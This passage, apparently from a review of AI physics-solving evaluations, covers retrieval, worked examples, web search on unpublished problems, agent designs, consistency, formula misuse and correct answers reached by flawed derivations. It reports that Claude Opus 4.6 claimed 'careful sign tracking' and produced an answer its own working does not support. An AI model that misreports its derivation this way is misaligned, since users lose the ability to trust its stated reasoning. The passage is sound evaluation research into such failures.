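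Many course assistants use retrieval mainly to keep answers close to the teacher's material. *Stan* (2026) describes a thermodynamics assistant that finds textbook sections through the book's index. The assistant extracts search terms with both fixed text patterns and a small language model, so search still works if the model fails. It gives extra weight to earlier pages, where the book introduces basic ideas. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) and *NotebookLM as a Socratic physics tutor* (2025) describe assistants that cite their sources, so students can check answers against the course material.

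A high score for such an assistant doesn't necessarily mean that its answers are correct. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) evaluates an assistant across several courses without human-written answers. Two of its four measures use the assistant's own answer as the reference. They can show whether that answer agrees with the retrieved text, but an assistant that misread a physics problem could still score well. Retrieval also has little room to improve results on ordinary first-year problems, at least those posed in text, because o4-mini solved nearly all of them without retrieval in Bralin and Rebello's tests.

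### Worked examples for a research calculation

Models have more room to improve on research calculations, and physicists often have their own solved cases to supply. Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, tested what kind of material helps most. They chose the material by hand instead of using a retriever, so their experiment measures only how the model uses it, without search errors.

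The task was to find the degrees of freedom in modified theories of gravity. The number of degrees of freedom is half the number of starting values needed to determine how a system evolves. A free particle moving along a line needs a position and a velocity, so it has one degree of freedom. In general relativity, the metric that describes spacetime has ten components but only two degrees of freedom at each point. To find them in a new theory, a physicist solves the equations for the background spacetime, expands the theory to second order in small disturbances, and eliminates the variables that do not evolve independently.

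In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used the algebra program Maple to attempt each of nine problems four times, once with each of four sets of material. Eight of the problems applied a recent framework to cases not yet worked out in the literature.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ten worked examples | 60,000 | 5 of 9 |
| Three varied worked examples | 18,000 | 5 of 9 |
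| Three examples tailored to earlier failures | 24,000 | 7 of 9 |
| A written method without examples | 2,000 | 3 of 9 |

Hell and Thiele conclude that the model needs worked examples as well as a description of the method. With only the description, it did little of the calculation in Maple and restarted the program about nine times per problem, compared with about twice when it had examples. However, they did not test the model without any added material, and they used only one run per problem, so a difference of two problems is uncertain.

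The tailored set also had an advantage it wouldn't have on future problems, because the researchers wrote it after seeing the model fail on the same nine problems. They replaced one of the three varied examples with one that involved higher derivatives, a common source of errors. They also added advice on solving the background equations and a note that "flat background" means ordinary flat spacetime, not an expanding universe.

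With the tailored set, the model solved four problems that it had failed with the three varied examples, and failed two that it had solved. In three of the four new successes, the model had previously misread "flat background", so the note probably explains them. The fourth involved higher derivatives, as did the new example. In both new failures, the model included disturbances of spacetime but not those of a scalar field. Of the three varied examples, only the one that the researchers had removed included both.

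The examples also changed the model's choice of method. On a problem about a well-known theory of the early universe, it used two different approaches, both of which worked. With the earlier sets, it introduced an extra field to remove the higher derivatives, a standard trick it had evidently learned in training, while with the tailored set it kept the original form and followed the procedure in the new example.

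Most of these runs had extended reasoning switched off. Hell and Thiele repeated four failed runs with a reasoning allowance of 1,024 tokens, and all four failed again. That is very little for a long calculation, so the result doesn't show how the model would do at high reasoning effort.

They plan to test a version in which the model itself retrieves parts of the examples. Their nine problems would be difficult for a retriever that relies on wording, because they all ask for the quadratic action for some type of disturbance in nearly the same words. The example a solver needs depends on features such as higher derivatives, which may become apparent only after the calculation begins.

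## Web search and computing tools on unpublished research problems

Hell and Thiele selected their model's source material by hand, whereas an agent with web search has to find its own. In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* compared five agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, with and without web search. The best agent solved 49 with search and 46 without. Search made little difference to most of the others, and one agent did worse with it.

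### Fifty calculations from specialists

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems related to current research, with unpublished answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. Some contributors used results from their notes, but more often they changed something, such as a parameter, in a calculation from one of their recent papers. The researchers call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known techniques are enough to solve them. A specialist could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer.

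The topics range from black holes to a game in which two players hide in three holes and take turns ordering air strikes. The researchers did not discard problems that models could solve, so the set is not biased towards hard cases in the way PhysUniBench is. However, it leans towards fields in which the researchers knew people and fields that produce checkable calculations.

The researchers rewrote questions that called for formulas so that the answers were numbers. One question originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final version specifies the solid's electrical response, the axion's speed and the strength of its coupling to light, then asks for the rate at two axion masses. The researchers also included values that don't affect the answer, so a prompt doesn't reveal which quantities matter.

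### The black-string problem

A black string is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. In this problem, it lies in a four-dimensional curved spacetime between two boundaries (branes) that meet at an edge (the defect). The task is to find the Page time, when the entropy of the radiation stops rising.

In this kind of theory, the entropy is proportional to the area of a minimal surface, and there are two candidate surfaces. One runs from the defect to a brane and has a constant area A₁. The other runs from the defect through the horizon to the defect on the far side, and its area A₂(t) grows with time. The smaller area determines the entropy, so the entropy rises until A₂(t) = A₁.

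The prompt states the problem in two sentences and doesn't name the paper the problem builds on. Chandra and colleagues expected a solver to find that paper, adapt its five-dimensional equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. The equations are singular at the end points, so the solver works out a series approximation near each end and starts the program slightly inside. The program then guesses a missing starting value, computes the solution across the interval, and adjusts the guess until the solution fits at both ends.

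GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem with and without search, while Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek failed both times. With search, Gemini and GLM used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without search, all three calculated the lengths of curves, which would have been right in three dimensions, instead of the areas of surfaces.

### Results with and without search

In both conditions, agents could write and run programs on a small virtual computer. They had eight hours per problem, or 20 hours in total for a set of four linked problems, and no spending limit. All the models ran at their highest reasoning setting. The conditions were meant to differ only in web access, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the computing tools.

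| Agent | Solved with search | Solved without | Only with search | Only without | Cost per problem with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 | 3 | 0 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 | 2 | 2 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 | 5 | 2 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 | 6 | 4 | $0.75 |
| GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 | 6 | 11 | $6.23 |

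GLM's cost is calculated at list prices, but the researchers paid $180 for a subscription that covered both of its runs. Astra cost half as much as Opus because it used 37 million tokens, compared with 211 million for Opus. DeepSeek used more than a billion tokens but was the cheapest. Search raised Astra's cost from $95 to $116, while Opus cost less with search than without it.

To save time and money, Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition. The total number of successes was almost the same with and without search, but many individual results changed. Of the 250 pairs of results, 22 were successes only with search and 19 only without it. Some of these changes must be due to chance, but one run per condition isn't enough to tell which.

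Three agents solved a fluid-flow problem only when they had search, and three did the same on a problem about identifying a quantum field theory. Agents also failed some problems with search that they solved without it, but no two agents did so on the same problem. Search seems to have helped with a few problems, and many of these failures seem to have been accidental.

GLM's result fits this reading. Four of its 11 losses were the linked problems, where GLM, in the run with search, made an early sign error that carried through all four. On the other 46 problems, GLM solved 21 with search and 22 without.

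Astra's three failures without search may have had little to do with missing information. It wrongly dismissed two of the problems as impossible, and on each of the three it used less than a fifth of the tokens it used with search. One of the three problems is to determine whether a series of standard operations can turn one network into another, and how many it takes. The prompt supplies both networks, so there is little to look up. A difference of three problems between single runs is also weak evidence.

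Search also can't be the reason scores are so much higher here than on the original CritPt, because Astra and Opus each solved 92% of the problems without it.

### Have the models memorized the literature?

Because search made so little difference, Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. Their best example is a problem about a microstate, a smooth spacetime without a horizon that some string theorists study in connection with black holes. The prompt refers to a paper and gives values for the parameters of its solution, but not the solution itself. A human would have to look up the paper to know what the symbols mean. Astra and Opus solved it without search, while DeepSeek solved it only with search.

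The models might instead have derived what they needed. That is hard to believe for the microstate problem, where the symbols mean little without the paper. It is more plausible for the black string problem, because a solver who knows what the terms mean can derive the equations from general relativity. This still requires a good memory for definitions and methods, but not for a particular paper's formulas.

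Models may also have derived the solution to a problem about one-dimensional systems of fermions. The expected solution uses a construction from a May 2026 paper. Astra, Opus and Gemini, all released that September, solved the problem without search. If the paper was too recent to be in their training data, they must have relied on earlier work or worked out the construction themselves.

The researchers supplied the necessary papers for the four linked problems in both conditions. This can't explain the overall result, because leaving out those problems changes the gap between conditions only for GLM.

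A more serious difficulty is that many of the problems don't require any particular paper. The problem about a game with three holes includes all the rules, and all five agents solved it both times. Some of the condensed matter problems give the entire matrix that the solver must analyse. Equal scores on such problems can't be used to judge memory, so the average over all 50 may understate how much search helps when a solver does need a paper.

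Ten of DeepSeek's results changed between the two runs, so, allowing for chance, its net gain of two problems is compatible with anything from a loss of about four to a gain of about eight. The small average effect therefore only weakly supports the inference. The better evidence is that the two strongest agents could solve individual problems that depend on a specific paper, such as the one about microstates.

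A sharper test would compare problems based on papers published before and after each model's training. *PRL-BENCH* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) partly covers the later group. Its 100 tasks are based on papers published in *Physical Review Letters* between August 2025 and March 2026, some of which were probably too recent for the models to have seen. The models could run code but not search the web, since a search might have found the source papers.

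The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44 out of 100. For most of the six models, about half of the errors were wrong formulas or concepts, and 20% to 30% were calculation errors. We would expect this pattern from models that can neither recall nor look up the right formula. But Miao and colleagues tested older models and used GPT-5 to grade intermediate steps as well as answers, so the contrast with *TheoPhysEval* has several possible causes.

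### Misleading papers and wrong reference answers

A retrieved paper can mislead an agent much as a retrieved Olympiad problem can. One question in *TheoPhysEval* about particles carried around by a pair of vortices cites a related paper. With search, Opus used the paper's starting conditions instead of the different ones specified in the prompt. It used the prompt's conditions and solved the problem when it worked without search.

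This is the only one of the 19 losses that Chandra and colleagues trace to a retrieved text. Gemini and GLM also failed the black-string problem without search, so the five-dimensional formulas did not cause a loss for either model. In Opus's other loss, the model repeatedly hit its output limit. It had read very little in that run, so search is unlikely to be the reason.

The researchers at first thought that Astra had failed several more problems. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' reference solutions, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected versions. This check would probably have missed any case where Astra and an expert gave the same wrong answer, which is a real possibility because some contributors used AI tools in their solutions.

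Astra's one remaining failure is also debatable. The problem shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The intended equation includes derivatives of order 1/5 and 1/3, and a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. Few physicists would expect a "differential equation" to include either, and Chandra and colleagues accept that the problem might seem unfair. They would have given credit for any equation that fitted the curve well, but no agent found one.

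Future scores for agents with web search will be harder to interpret, because a new agent could find the answers without doing the calculations. The problems and their answers are now online, and a solution to one of them appeared in a paper soon after the tests.

### Computing tools and agent design on CritPt

Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on the 70 problems in CritPt. Coding tools alone raised its score from 5.7% to around 10%, or about three more correct answers, and adding web search raised it to 12.6%, or about two more. The researchers had written the problems so that nobody could find the answers online, although a search might still turn up a useful method.

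Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) describes a system of the same name that divides a problem among nine roles, all played by the same model. A surveyor lists relevant techniques, and a planner writes a strategy and a set of checks that the answer must pass, such as having the right units. An orchestrator then assigns questions to a researcher, which works them out in prose, or to a "computer", which writes and runs Python.

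A reviewer tries to refute each result before the system accepts it. A senior critic looks for contradictions between accepted results, and an adjudicator decides whether the critic's objections are valid. Finally, a formatter writes out the answer. None of the roles can search the web.

| Model | CritPt score alone | With physics-intern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0% | 21.4% |
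| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% |

Hugging Face credits the division into roles, and supports this with tests on CritPt's one public example. The problem concerns a quantum computation that stores two units of information in four physical ones so that it can detect errors. The solver must find F(p), the probability that a result is correct if it passes the error check, where p is the chance of a fault in each operation. Faults can occur in five places, with 16 possibilities at each, which gives 16⁵ ≈ 1.05 million combinations.

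Alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved this problem in two of 40 attempts. Its most common answer was F(p) = 1, which would mean that no harmful error ever gets past the check. The researchers then tried three ways of organizing more work:

- Generating many answers and repeatedly combining them gave a success rate of 35%, at about 20 times the cost of one attempt.
- A simpler system, in which one manager writes instructions for temporary helpers, reached 85%.
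- The system with nine roles succeeded in all 20 runs.

The last two could run Python, but the first apparently could not, and neither could the model alone. Programs are well suited to going through a million combinations, so access to code may explain most of the improvement. Hugging Face doesn't report results for a single model with Python, which would be the obvious comparison.

Kimi's large gain also came partly from having more output tokens available. When Hugging Face ran Kimi alone on its own servers, the model reached its limit of 65,536 output tokens on 56 of the 70 problems without giving an answer. Physics-intern spread the work over about 32 calls per problem, each with its own limit.

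Checking made up 37% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's output, and calculations made up 36%. The critic raised 234 objections across the 70 problems. About 15% challenged an accepted result, and the adjudicator upheld 60% of those. The system often reversed itself, but these figures don't show how often it was right to do so, because the CritPt answers are private.

Gemini 3.1 Pro with physics-intern cost less than $5 per problem. GPT-5.5 Pro scored about the same without it (30.6%) but cost around $14 per problem. In early trials, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 seemed to gain less from physics-intern than the Gemini models did. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 35.7% on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard without any agent software. All these scores come from the original CritPt, which probably rejected many correct answers, so some of physics-intern's gain could come from answers that were easier for the grading server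 to parse.

### Why solving set problems is not research

By October 2026, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics but had made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Hugging Face suggests this may be because agents get less feedback in physics. Programmers can run tests and mathematicians can use proof checkers, but theoretical physicists often have neither a formal proof nor an experiment to expose a wrong step.

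Chandra and colleagues point out that before anyone can do a calculation, somebody has to build a theory, choose a question to answer with it, and put that question in a form that a person or a program can calculate. The contributors to their benchmark had already done this, and they knew that each problem had an answer.

When a research problem proves too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is still interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at changing direction in this way. When asked to propose new problems, agents also tend to focus on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The researchers base these impressions on their own use of agents and on conversations, and they acknowledge that others may have had different experiences.

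Even without those abilities, agents have changed how physicists can train students. Supervisors used to give new doctoral students calculations like these so that they could learn the techniques and get a first original result. Because an agent can supply the answer for a few dollars, Chandra and colleagues now consider such calculations suitable only if everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem.

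## Reliability across attempts, changed conditions and derivations

A supervisor who gives an agent a new calculation usually has no reference answer to check the result against. "Reliable" can then mean that the model gets such problems right every time, that it still gets them right when the conditions change, or that its derivation justifies its answer. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, and an ordinary benchmark score measures none of them directly.

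### Right four times out of four

Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol four times on every question in their corrected benchmarks. They report mean@4 and pass@4 but not all-4 accuracy, the share of questions that the model got right all four times. Given their other figures, all-4 accuracy must fall within a fairly narrow range.

On CritPt, the model attempted each of 54 questions four times and was right in 189 of the 216 attempts. It solved 51 questions at least once and 48 at least twice, so three were solved exactly once. The 48 questions account for 186 right answers, six short of the maximum of 192. Each of them had at most two misses, so the six misses fall on three to six questions. The model therefore solved 42 to 45 questions, or 78% to 83% of the set, on every attempt.

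The same steps work for the other five benchmarks. On HLE-Physics, the model was right in 365 of 464 attempts. It solved 106 of the 116 questions at least once and 19 at most once, so it must have solved between 65 and 81 on all four attempts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean@4 | Pass@4 | All-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 116 | 78.7% | 91.4% | 56–70% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 | 87.2% | 98.0% | 71–80% |
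| CritPt | 54 | 87.5% | 94.4% | 78–83% |
| PHYBench | 87 | 90.2% | 95.4% | 79–86% |
| UGPhysics | 82 | 92.1% | 93.9% | 89–90% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 91–93% |

The model was least consistent on the questions that experts wrote for testing. It solved 48 of the 49 questions in CMT-Benchmark at least once, but between 9 and 13 of those only some of the time. It had tools on the three expert-written sets but not on the other three, so a lack of tools can't explain the difference. On ordinary first-year problems, models were already consistent in early 2025, when o3-mini solved 94% of 408 text-only textbook problems on all five attempts.

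All-4 accuracy is also more sensitive to grading mistakes than mean@4, because one wrongly rejected answer makes the whole question count as a failure. If the grader rejected 1% of right answers at random, about 4% of the questions that the model solved on all four attempts would appear inconsistent.

Someone who can't check an answer can ask the question again and compare the answers. Across all six benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 227 wrong answers. Of these, 123 were on questions it also got right at least once, so a user who asked four times would see conflicting answers. The other 104 were on 26 questions it never solved. Some of those answers may also have conflicted with one another, so comparing four attempts would expose at least 54% of the wrong answers.

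Agreement between attempts doesn't prove that an answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Feynman diagram problem described earlier. When attempts disagree, a majority vote doesn't always select the right answer either. On 19 of the 462 questions, only one of the four answers was right.

### New numbers in the same problem

A model that has memorized the solution to a problem may fail if the numbers change. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 problems and software that changes the constants in each one. Each problem had three variants, and a model got credit only if it answered all three to within 1%.

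OpenAI's o1 solved 75% of the original problems but got credit for 55% under the stricter rule. The average drop across 15 models, all from July 2025 or earlier, was 22.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

The scoring rule alone could produce a drop of this size. A model that always solves half of the problems and solves each of the others half of the time, regardless of the numbers in them, would score 75% on a single attempt. It would get all three variants right on 56% of the problems (50% + 50% × 0.5³), which is almost exactly o1's result. To separate memorization from inconsistency, the researchers would have to run the original problems three times as well, or report the average accuracy on the variants.

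Faulty variants could add to the drop, because one wrong stored answer is enough for the model to lose credit for the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues describe human checks on the original problems but none on the variants. *EngTrace*, an engineering benchmark that also generates problems from templates, redraws the numbers until the situation is physically possible.

A paired comparison with only one altered version of each problem found a much smaller effect, though in school mathematics. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on 1,000 such problems fell by 1.3 points when names or numbers changed. Writing code did not make the model more consistent. The wording of a problem also seems to matter little. In *EngTrace* (2025), paraphrasing 275 problems changed the scores of nine of the 11 models by no more than 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, and none of the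 changes was statistically significant.

So if a model solves a problem but gets it wrong after a student changes the numbers, the cause is probably the ordinary inconsistency between attempts rather than the model being able to solve only one version of the problem. But no comparable test on physics problems is available for the leading models of late 2026.

### When the familiar formula no longer applies

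Changing the numbers in a problem matters more if the usual formula is not valid for the new ones. The warming effect of extra carbon dioxide, called its radiative forcing, is about 5.35 ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre, where C₀ is the original concentration and C the new one. For a small increase, the linear approximation 5.35(C − C₀)/C₀ is accurate enough. If the concentration rises from 280 to 285 parts per million, the logarithm gives 0.095 and the approximation 0.096. If it doubles to 560, the logarithm gives 3.71 and the approximation 5.35, which is 44% too high.

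Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, built a test from 72 cases of this kind, mostly in atmospheric science. The study, from November 2026, follows up the same group's work on environmental calculations. For each case, the researchers wrote four versions of a problem:

- one in which the standard formula holds;
- one in which a single changed condition makes it fail;
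- the changed problem with a sentence that gives the correct formula;
- the changed problem with a sentence that only warns against the standard treatment.

The standard formula had to give an answer within 2% of the correct one in the first version and at least 15% off in the second. Each case came with 20 sets of numbers, and the models answered with short programs whose results had to be within 5% of the correct value.

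Nine open models, some tested with reasoning both on and off, lost between 13 and 57 points when the standard formula no longer applied. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 lost 12 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 28. Between a third and two-thirds of the open models' wrong answers were within 2% of the value given by the standard formula, which means many errors came from using the formula where it doesn't hold rather than from faulty arithmetic.

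### Warnings help less than formulas

Supplying the correct formula removed most of the loss. The warning alone recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points. Asking a model to judge the formula's validity before solving the problem changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

DeepSeek V4 Flash had some ability to detect when a formula fails. It labelled the standard formula invalid in 32% of the changed problems and 6% of the unchanged ones. But these labels hardly affected its calculations. When it answered a changed problem incorrectly, it gave the standard formula's value about half the time, whether it had labelled that formula valid or invalid.

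Part of the difficulty is finding the right replacement formula. On 17 of the cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 23% of the changed problems unaided, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% when given only that formula. A physicist who knows which formula applies should therefore put it in the prompt rather than rely on the model to pick it from a longer list.

All of these DeepSeek results come from runs with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on made a large difference for strong models on a related test, in which researchers changed one condition in each of 46 textbook problems so that the original method no longer worked.

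| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.3% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B (38 of the 46 problems) | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (38 of the 46 problems) | 8.8% | 28.9% |

The drop of 13 to 57 points that the paper's abstract reports for "frontier LLMs" comes from open models with at most 31 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on scored higher on the altered textbook problems (98.6%) than on the originals (92.8%). This may be partly because the researchers, in their earlier study, kept an altered problem only if a strong model could solve it. They did not test GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on for the 72 cases, which include less common formulas, such as the square-root law for methane.

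For smaller models, reasoning sometimes widened the gap between original and changed problems. Qwen3-8B lost 31 points on the 72 cases with reasoning off and 53 with it on. On the textbook set, reasoning raised the model's accuracy on both kinds of problem, but more on the originals, from 27% to 54%.

The researchers also trained two small models by rewarding correct final answers. On the cases the models learned, they gave more correct answers but became worse at telling when the standard formula applied, by 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

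A user who can't check the answer may have trouble spotting this kind of error, because the wrong formula passes some of the usual tests. The straight-line formula for carbon dioxide, for example, has the right units and gives the right result for small changes. A rough estimate of the size would catch only some of the errors, because the original method's answer was off by a factor of two or more in only about half of 280 altered textbook problems. A more useful check is to compare the formula's assumptions with the numbers in the problem.

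### Right answers with false steps

A correct final answer can follow from a faulty derivation. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to each solve 79 hard, text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps.

Of the 237 solutions, 154 had correct answers, and 24 of those (16%) contained at least one false step. A false statement counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it, but a missing proof did not. The researchers then sorted the 24 solutions by the role the false step played.

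| Role of the false step | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In a line of work that the model dropped or later corrected | 8 |
| A side remark that the answer did not need | 7 |
| A numerical or algebraic error that left the answer unchanged | 7 |
| Part of the argument for the answer | 2 |

In the second group, a model correctly calculated the amplitude of a wave passing through a slab whose properties change with time, but described the wave's phase incorrectly. One solution in the third group contained the same wrong factor of ±1 in two places, so the factor cancelled.

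In the two remaining solutions, wrong reasoning happened to lead to the right answer. One question was whether a particular resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many eigenvalues of a certain equation are below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them must be equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still correct.

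Two cases out of 154 is just over 1%, so lucky answers from these models pose little risk to a researcher who needs only the final result. The 83 solutions with wrong answers pose a much greater risk. A student who studies the derivation has more reason to be careful, because a false side remark can teach bad physics even when the answer is right.

The count of 24 is uncertain. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models separately debated all of them. The two methods agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both identified a false step, it was the same step only half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements, including those about 16 of the 24. GPT-5.5 also took part in the debate about solutions it had written.

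The team found faults in the exam too. It corrected the reference answers to 14 of the 79 questions and had already dropped 11 others as ill-posed or open to more than one answer. These 25 are about a quarter of the 99 questions it examined closely. The audit by Ansari and colleagues also found many defects in the exam's physics section.

Whether a false step should lose marks depends on what the question asks for. When a question requests a derivation, *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, requires more than a correct final formula. It accepts any valid derivation and does not penalize mistakes that the model explicitly corrects, but it does penalize an unresolved contradiction in a necessary part of the argument. Under this rule, both lucky solutions would fail, and most of the other 22 would probably pass.

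### Asking another model to check the working

Yeadon and colleagues also had eight models look for the first false step in each solution. Giving the models a reference answer raised their average detection rate by 30 points when the solution's answer was wrong, but made no measurable difference when the answer was right but a step was false.

The markers were mostly checking whether a solution's answer matched the reference answer. When the researchers gave them a flawed solution's own wrong answer as the reference, the share of these solutions in which they reported an error fell by 66 percentage points, to well below the share with no reference answer. When sound solutions came with a wrong reference answer, the markers reported errors much more often, usually in the middle of the working.

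For users who don't have a reference answer, the results from marking without one are more relevant, and these depended heavily on which model did the marking. Claude Fable 5 reported an error in 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash reported one in 97% of the flawed solutions but also in 92% of the sound ones, so its warnings did little to distinguish between them.

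Overall, 45% of the solutions contained a false step, compared with about 19% of those that Fable 5 passed and about 94% of those in which it reported an error. A second model's approval therefore makes an error less likely, but doesn't rule one out on questions this hard. These figures may slightly overstate Fable 5's accuracy, because the lead author had consulted it on about three of the disputed labels.

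### Derivations in quantum field theory

Quantum field theory combines quantum mechanics with special relativity and underlies particle physics. It requires long derivations in which a lost sign or factor changes the result. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 39 models on 75 problems in the subject. Twelve models scored above 95%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75.

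Algebra software checked each answer first, and Claude Opus 5 graded those for which the software found no match. The software accepted 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, which left 32% to Claude Opus 5. Three experts checked 60 responses from various models and agreed with Claude Opus 5's verdicts on final answers 98% of the time, which makes the high scores credible.

The problems are probably easier than their "hard graduate" to early research label suggests. GPT-4o solved 57% of them but scored only 9% on the graduate problems in TPBench. The scores are still good evidence that leading models can carry out standard calculations in the field. They are less useful for ranking those models, because each problem is worth 1.3 points.

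Among the higher-scoring half of the models, 32% of failures came from not following instructions, such as not putting a correct answer in a box. In another 23%, the model gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the problem called for. For example, one problem defined a conserved charge with a particular normalization. Kimi K3 derived the right expression, but then multiplied it by the coupling constant e to get the more conventional form, which made its final answer wrong. A user could catch this error without redoing the calculation by checking the final answer against the question's definitions.

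Liu and colleagues also checked whether correct answers followed from the derivations shown. On average across the 39 models, 7.2% of correct answers did not. The rate was about 20% to 40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

These rates are much less certain than the scores. Claude Opus 5 made the judgements, and on this question it agreed with the experts only 73% of the time, which is too low to measure a 7% rate precisely. The low rates for the strongest models fit the Durham result, where only two of 154 correct answers lacked a valid argument, though that study covered different questions and people took part in the labelling.

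Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive the central charge, a number that characterizes a quantum field theory, for a system that depends on a parameter λ. The last line of its working simplifies to 2 for every λ. The model then wrote "After careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave the correct answer, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which does not follow from that line. For λ = 2, the correct value is −26.

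The model probably reproduced the formula from its training data. For a well-known system like this one, a student who copied the answer would get full marks in a final-answer test but could not reproduce it from the model's working. A researcher who changed the system slightly would have a more serious problem, because there might be no published formula for the model to reproduce, and nothing in its working shows that it could derive one.

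## Comparing scores obtained under different setups

Two published scores show which of two models is better only if both models answered the same questions under the same conditions and the grading was equally fair to both. Someone choosing a product can accept a looser standard. Chandra and colleagues ran each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in its developer's own agent software, the natural choice for a customer. The scores compare the three packages fairly, but are weaker evidence about the models themselves. They ran DeepSeek and GLM in other companies' software, and acknowledge that other pairings might do better.

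### Settings of seven evaluations

The two CritPt leaderboards in the table follow Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which calls for clear instructions and no solved examples. The rows marked "audit" come from the re-marking project by Ansari and colleagues.

| Evaluation | Prompt and demonstrations | Tools | Reasoning effort | Attempts | Grader | Multi-part answers | Questions left out |
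|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics, original paper | Zero-shot, worded for each answer type | None | No setting | 1 | Rules, then GPT-4o | Split into separate problems where possible, then all-or-nothing | Figures, proofs, estimates, explanations |
| PhoPile, text questions | Zero-shot, or one to three retrieved problems with answers | None | No setting | 1 | GPT-4, marks out of 10 | A separate mark for each part | Questions with figures |
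| PHYBench, audit before correction | Zero-shot | None | High | 4 | PHYBench's own program | One formula per question | 400 without public solutions |
| CritPt, original leaderboard | Zero-shot | None | Several, listed separately | 5 | Authors' server | All-or-nothing | One example with a public answer |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Zero-shot | Python, no internet | Several, listed separately | 5 | Authors' server | All-or-nothing | 30 that seven models always solved |
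| CritPt, audit after correction | Zero-shot | Differ by model | High or maximum | 4 | Language model with reviewers' solutions | All-or-nothing | 14 unreviewed, 2 defective |
| TheoPhysEval | Zero-shot | Code, with or without web search | Highest available | 1 | Stored numerical answers | A separate mark for each linked problem | None for being too easy |

Three of these rows are versions of CritPt, and any two of them differ in their tools, questions or grader. A CritPt score therefore means little unless the reader knows which version it comes from.

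Epoch AI takes the CritPt results on its site from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, so agreement between the two sites does not independently confirm a score.

### Two misleading pairs

On 100 PHYBench questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. Both models worked at high effort without tools and made four attempts per question, and PHYBench's own program marked their answers. But when Ansari and colleagues dropped 13 defective questions and had a language model mark new answers, the two models scored almost the same, with 89.9% for Gemini and 90.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

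Dropping questions can't explain the change. Even if Gemini had received full credit on all 13, it would still have been eight points ahead on the other 87. The program evidently rejected more of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers than of Gemini's, perhaps because the two models write formulas differently. So using the same grader for two models is fair only if it makes mistakes at about the same rate on both.

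The second pair comes from the audit's corrected version of CritPt, where the open model Kimi K3 scored 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.6%. The questions, reference answers and grader were the same, but Kimi K3 worked in Codex with web search and other tools, while Gemini had none. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 tools and search, its CritPt score more than doubled, so they could account for much or all of Kimi K3's 12-point lead. Kimi K3 may still be the stronger model, because it also led on the original leaderboard, where neither model had tools. It scored 23.4% there and Gemini 17.7%, a difference of 20 correct answers out of 350.

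### Sampling error

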